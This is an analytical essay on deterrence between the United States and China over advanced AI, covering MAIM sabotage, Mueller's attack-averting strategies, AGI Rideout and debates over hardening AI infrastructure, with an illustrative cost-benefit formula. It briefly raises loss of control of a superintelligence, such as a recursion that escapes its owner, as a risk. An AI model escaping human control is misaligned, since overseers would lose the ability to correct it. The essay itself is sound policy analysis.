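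Without inspections, governments would have to rely on outward signs. Jason Ross Arnold examines these in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold notes that a government can count chips and data centres, but that progress may come from better algorithms instead. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

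Arnold describes two mistakes the United States might make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a powerful new design and do nothing. More spying would reduce both risks, but a spy who can monitor a rival's research can often steal it too, so the rival may treat any spying as an attack.

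Hendrycks and Khoja respond that verification could gradually supplement espionage, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis had already noticed that this plan is circular, because a state would use the threat to obtain inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Starting with espionage would avoid this problem only if the spies were good enough, which RAND and Arnold doubt.

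Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely the whole sequence is, taking the United States as the leader:

- There is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone built superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months.
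- If it did, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgements, and modest changes to them matter. The result would be 51 per cent if each step were 80 per cent likely, and below 13 per cent if each were 50 per cent likely. Delaney's figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would sabotage American AI and the United States would not back down. MAIM would therefore lead to a confrontation in two cases for every three in which it restrained the United States.

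### The hair trigger

Rehman and colleagues expected each side to study the other's AI research with near-paranoid intensity, and often to misread it, because the moment of danger would be hard to recognise. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Arnold explains how such a balance might fail. Each government reasons that its rival will attack if the rival thinks the other side is close to superintelligence, and that whichever side is attacked will lose. So each is tempted to attack first and knows that the other is too.

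Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection applies to any race to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence on rivals and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even without MAIM, and that MAIM's escalation ladders, talks and inspections are meant to make mistakes less common.

They are right that the fear comes from the AGI race itself, and Mueller's own work treats preventive attack as a danger of that race. But a policy of sabotage could add to the danger. Hackers would have to gain access to a rival's systems in advance, and a government that found them there could not be sure how soon they planned to act. Leaders with a rehearsed plan for sabotage might also hesitate less than leaders who had to invent one.

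Hendrycks and Khoja go further and claim that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. There is little evidence for this. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be considering attacks on the other's AI. American officials assumed they were ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which applying AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to put it to better use afterwards. Chinese leaders would then want to steal American research, and sabotaging it would be counterproductive.

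If this describes Chinese thinking, MAIM could make matters worse by leading each government to see the other's AI as a mortal threat. But if the acceleration METR measured convinced Chinese leaders that they could never catch up, they would be tempted to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and agreed rules for limiting the conflict would then be useful.

Rehman and colleagues also objected that the threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. They expect opinion to shift toward this view as governments understand what superintelligence could do. But a justified threat can still be coercive, and its justification depends on whether the racing state is seeking dominance, which its rivals may be unable to confirm.

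### The nuclear comparison

Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD by making a first strike the official policy. The victim of a successful MAIM attack may also have no secure second strike, because it loses the AI it was counting on while the attacker keeps its own.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: an unmistakable red line, a visible attack, a clear culprit and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the means of retaliation would survive, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether the weapons would stay under control.

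Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they meant the comparison with MAD only as a teaching aid. They write that MAIM does not depend on retaliation and that the risk of sabotage may deter a state even if it could never find out who was responsible. They see a closer parallel in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAD has worked although reality has often strained its assumptions.

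This resolves several items on the list. Sabotage can ruin a training run no matter who carries it out. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild sabotage to serve as a warning, which works only if the target recognises it as one. Engineers who found corrupted data might blame a software bug, and their government would then learn nothing about anyone's red line.

Without the comparison to nuclear deterrence, the long nuclear peace also gives little reason for confidence in MAIM. Iran is a poor substitute as a precedent because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them.

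Another difference is that governments own nuclear weapons and can order their forces not to use them, while in the United States private companies build the most advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most of the leading companies are planning for a recursion. To prevent one, China would have to frighten the American government into stopping those companies, and the government would need both the power and the will to do so. Mueller points out that private ownership would also complicate any attempt to keep American AI vulnerable to reassure China.

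Hendrycks and Khoja do not address this problem. Delaney expects the US government to take a more active role if China begins sabotaging American projects. That seems likely, but by then the threat would already have failed to deter.

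## Mueller's strategies for preventing attacks on AI programmes

MAIM's inventors want governments to fear sabotage enough to give up a bid for dominance. Mueller's September 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues addresses the reverse problem of how a government can keep rivals from attacking its advanced AI programme. "Averting Attacks Against AGI Development" sorts the available measures into three strategies and considers how well they combine.

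Mueller argues that an AI race can cause a war only if it gives some leader a motive to use force, such as fear or a sense of invincibility, and that leader then concludes that using force is a good idea. Most discussion of AI and war concerns the motive, so Mueller concentrates on the decision.

### What Mueller assumes

Mueller expected no AGI before the 2030s and assumed that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to make wide use of it. The acceleration that METR measured in 2026 suggests that AGI could come sooner. His strategies would still apply in that case, because leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe about a rival's progress, but a government would have less time to build defences.

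The chapter defines preventive attack more loosely than *Striking First* did. The definition includes any use of force or related means, such as hacking, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat. It would cover sabotage by a government that feared a rival would lose control of its own AI project, which the stricter definition left out. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves, or people, from researchers to investors.

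Mueller writes mainly about the United States and China, but warns that China may prefer to be a "fast follower", which would require spying more than sabotage. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private lab, and so fear an American victory less. If so, the United States could spend a great deal on missile defences and still fail to stop China from stealing what it wanted.

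### Protect and preempt

A government can make an attack look unlikely to succeed. It can intercept missiles and intruders, hide facilities, build decoys, and harden potential targets. Hardening varies with the target, since a data centre needs protection from missiles, software from hackers, and an engineer from assassination or bribery. The government can also spread the work over many sites, some of them in allied countries, and prepare to rebuild quickly.

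These measures do not depend on a threat or promise that a rival might disbelieve. But Mueller points out that the government bears most of their burden in advance, whether or not anyone was going to attack. Part of that burden is that duplicate sites and strict security slow research, and delay seems worse the more a government expects to gain from reaching AGI first. The governments most anxious about the race may therefore be the least willing to protect themselves.

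Protection can also fail at a single neglected point. If a company guards its data centres well but relies on one exposed power station, an attacker can attack the power station instead, and the money spent on the data centres will have bought little protection.

Concealment may be especially difficult. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Heitzenrater and colleagues, including Mueller, advise the US military to look for uses of AI that take advantage of deception and cyber resilience. But that advice is for armed forces, and a large data centre is harder to hide than a missile launcher. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the biggest ones take up too much space and give off too much heat for companies to easily put them underground.

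"Preempt" in the strategy's name refers to a more aggressive option, destroying the rival's means of attack before it can use them. Mueller acknowledges that this amounts to launching preventive attacks of one's own, and that it could set off a major war between the United States and China.

### Threaten and respond

Threatening retaliation may be cheaper, at least for the United States, which already pays for armed forces designed to fight China. Hackers and missile crews risk far fewer losses than an invading army, so the retaliation has to punish the attacking country itself. Mueller argues that it also has to do more than damage that country's AI industry, which a state losing the AI race might willingly sacrifice.

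The main difficulty with threatening punishment is making the threat credible. American nuclear and conventional forces probably discourage large attacks, since crippling the whole American AI industry with missiles would take far more than a few low-casualty strikes. Below some level of damage, though, a nuclear response is very unlikely, and neither side can be sure beforehand where that level lies. A smaller punishment is not terrifying enough to outweigh doubts that it will come, so a government has to work harder to convince its rival that it will follow through.

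Leaders can commit themselves in public, which makes backing down embarrassing, or draw explicit red lines. Mueller observes that American and Russian leaders have often declined to act on such threats in the past decade. He also mentions putting data centres near civilians, so that a strike would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend keeping them away from civilians in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), their summary of the MAIM proposal. Putting data centres in cities might deter more attacks, but it would turn the residents into hostages.

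Retaliation also requires establishing who carried out an attack. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and very few countries could mount one. A corrupted training run is much harder to trace, and a saboteur who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation.

### Reassure and reward

A government can also discourage an attack by improving the future its rival expects without one. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel as desperate as Japanese leaders did in 1941. To make defeat look less disastrous, the United States could let American and Chinese firms develop some AI together, or open enough of its work to scrutiny to calm fears about its ambitions. Even a multinational project that left China out might help if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to restrain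 it. A more drastic option, for which Mueller cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is to leave American AI infrastructure open to attack.

For now, Mueller expects reassurance to work better on other countries than on China. Reputations change slowly, and suspicious foreigners will notice whatever confirms their suspicions, so even an American slowdown might not make the United States look much less threatening. Vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to punish bad behaviour. A few nuclear warheads could clearly do that much damage, but American AI is spread over so many sites that making it vulnerable enough would be physically difficult, and private ownership complicates the task further.

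Governments can also break their promises, so Mueller favours rewards that continue only while the other side behaves well. Game theory helps explain why. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. When the United States and China play it once, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for both to sabotage. If they expect to play many times, a state that sabotages today can lose the benefits of later cooperation, which gives it a reason to hold back.

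### When an attack pays

Mueller gives no formula, but a simple one, with invented numbers, shows what each strategy changes. Suppose a state attacks a rival's AI programme when

*pL* > *C* + *qR*

Here *p* is the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, *L* the loss it expects if the rival wins the race, *C* the cost of attacking, *q* the chance that the rival identifies and punishes the attacker, and *R* the damage from that retaliation. Protection lowers *p*, threats raise *R*, better attribution raises *q*, and reassurance lowers *L*.

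Let *L* = 100, *p* = 0.3, *C* = 2, *q* = 0.5 and *R* = 40. The state would gain 30 and lose 22 by attacking, so it attacks. The table shows how the result changes.

| Change | *pL* | *C* + *qR* | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 22 | Yes |
| *p* falls to 0.2 | 20 | 22 | No |
| *q* rises to 0.8 | 30 | 34 | No |
| *L* falls to 60 | 18 | 22 | No |
| *p* falls to 0.27, *q* rises to 0.6 and *L* falls to 90 | 24.3 | 26 | No |

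The last row combines three modest improvements, none of which would be enough alone. A government that cannot afford strong defences or win much trust might still deter an attack by making all three.

Covert attacks are harder to stop. Suppose an attacker loses only 0.1 by hacking a training run and has a 5 per cent chance of being punished. Even if the attack has a 5 per cent chance of success, its expected gain is 5 and its expected loss is 0.1 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.1, so it is still worthwhile. This illustrates Mueller's warning that denial fails when an attacker has little to lose by trying. To deter the attack by protection alone, the defender would have to cut its chance of success to about 2 per cent.

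Better attribution would help more. With the other numbers unchanged, raising *q* from 5 to 13 per cent would be enough. But few governments would believe that a small hack would bring retaliation as heavy as a missile strike would. If *R* were 10 instead of 40, the defender would need to identify and punish the attacker about half the time.

### Where the strategies conflict

Any government would probably mix the strategies, but some combinations work badly. A state cannot fully protect its AI and also leave it vulnerable in order to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack, and the forces that make retaliation believable may also frighten the rival. Mueller adds that openly attacking a rival's military AI could convince the rival that war was coming.

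Other measures fit with all three strategies. The ability to trace covert attacks supports deterrence without threatening anyone who stays peaceful. Backup sites and repair plans give a state little power to attack others, although they cost money and reduce efficiency. Many forms of reassurance, including talks and trade, do not weaken a state's defences.

Mueller ends with three recommendations:

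- Governments should reduce the weaknesses that might tempt a major rival to attack, and employ teams to think like the attacker, because the most important weaknesses may not be the obvious ones. They should also improve attribution.
- A government that is ahead should avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its military power while its rival feels insecure.
- The United States and China should look for common interests in reducing AI risks and using AI for mutual benefit, which would make peace at least slightly more attractive to both.

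The advice against exaggeration is meant to lower *L*, and it fits the RAND finding, quoted by Import AI, on how leaders' expectations affect the risk of preventive attack. Mueller admits that the US government has little influence here, because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous change. He does not discuss the risk that playing down AGI could look like deception if AGI really would give its owner decisive military power. A rival that saw through it would then be more alarmed than before.

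Mueller expects deterrence to keep working against major wars, whose costs are obvious. He worries more about smaller attacks because they look safe but can escalate. He therefore advises governments not to launch clandestine attacks unless they are confident of the benefits and ready for exposure or escalation.

### AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium

In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller turned this thinking into a strategy for the United States called AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. They took inspiration from the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry.

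Rideout has two main parts. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that attacks on it would achieve less, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolved. Frelinger and Mueller want to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American technological progress. They think the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course the AI race takes, and should keep as many long-term options open as it can. They do not offer Rideout as a way to win or slow the race.

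In the formula, resilience lowers *p* for anyone thinking of attacking the United States. Countering AI-enabled weapons lowers *L* for the United States, because falling behind would do it less harm. American leaders would then have less reason to attack China's programme, but Chinese leaders would fear losing almost as much as before unless China made similar preparations. The strategies are also not meant to slow the race, so a well-defended project could still run an intelligence recursion and lose control of it.

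Mazarr proposed a related strategy in 2026 called Resilient Equilibrium. It also centres on resilience, including hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, but extends resilience to society as a whole through better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and public training. Mazarr adds formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI, closer intelligence on foreign AI programmes, and enough American investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

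Mazarr's case depends on how AI develops more than Rideout does. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power, but concedes that a sudden threshold could change leaders' calculations. Some of the elements also conflict with each other. The more the United States hides and disperses its data centres, the harder it is for China to confirm American assurances, and intensive spying could make a promise not to attack less convincing.

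### Whether to harden AI infrastructure

Rideout conflicts most sharply with MAIM over protecting AI from attack. Frelinger and Mueller would make American AI more resilient, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain "visible and vulnerable to each other". They advise against hardening that others might see as a drastic escalation.

The best argument for leaving AI projects vulnerable is that it restrains every side. A government has less to gain by racing if rivals can stop any dangerous project. Rivals that can no longer sabotage a project may turn to worse options, such as a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja predict a secretive and heavily hardened race would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. The period when defences are being built could be especially dangerous, because a rival would know its chance to act was disappearing. Israel attacked Osirak partly for this reason.

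Mueller's point that resilience gives a state little offensive power is true of backup generators and duplicate data centres, but it only partly answers this argument, because the rival fears the AI that the defences protect. The superpowers agreed to limit missile defences even though those could not attack anyone either.

The best argument for hardening is that an exposed project invites attack, including attack by mistake. A government that expects its AI to survive sabotage can take time to investigate a suspicious failure before it retaliates. A rival that expects sabotage to fail has less reason to plant hackers in the system beforehand. A company also can't easily leave a weakness that only China can exploit, since North Korea or a criminal group might find the same flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want companies to guard model weights from terrorists. They could reply that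 a project can be safe from terrorists and still exposed to a great power, which has missiles and better hackers. That is plausible for missiles, but it is harder to leave software exposed only to a great power.

On the earlier numbers, either policy could fail to prevent an attack. Hardening that cuts *p* from 0.3 to 0.2 prevents the attack only if the rival's expected loss, *L*, stays below 110. If the new defences look like preparation for conquest, they could push *L* above that and make attacking the rival's better option again. If a state instead leaves its AI so exposed that *p* rises to 0.5, *L* has to fall from 100 to below 44 to prevent the attack. Mueller's doubts about reputation suggest that vulnerability might not reassure the rival that much.

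Hardening is also expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja think that fixing the present weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort and make a developer much less competitive. This supports their case but is a problem for Rideout, which is supposed to avoid disrupting American progress. A company would pay for a duplicate data centre, while the whole country would benefit from avoiding a war, so companies left to themselves will probably build too little protection. Mueller expects them to resist sacrifices they see no need for, and the government has limited influence over them.

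Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive national AI strategy. If that is right, some of the spending on resilience could pay for itself. This is more plausible for stronger cybersecurity, which also helps prevent theft, than for protection against missiles.

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cooperative form of vulnerability. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and deliberately accepts "mutually assured compute destruction". Open research would leave rivals less to guess about, and the threat to destroy computing power could help enforce the delay. But this would take far more cooperation between the United States and China than exists today.

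How a rival reacts to hardening will depend largely on what it thinks the protected AI can do. Rideout thinks everyone is safer when nobody can destroy AI infrastructure, much as with Cold War missile submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues see a bid for superintelligence as closer to a perfect missile defence. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive AGI, the submarine comparison fits fears of conquest better, but it would not reassure a rival that expects the AI to escape its owner's control.
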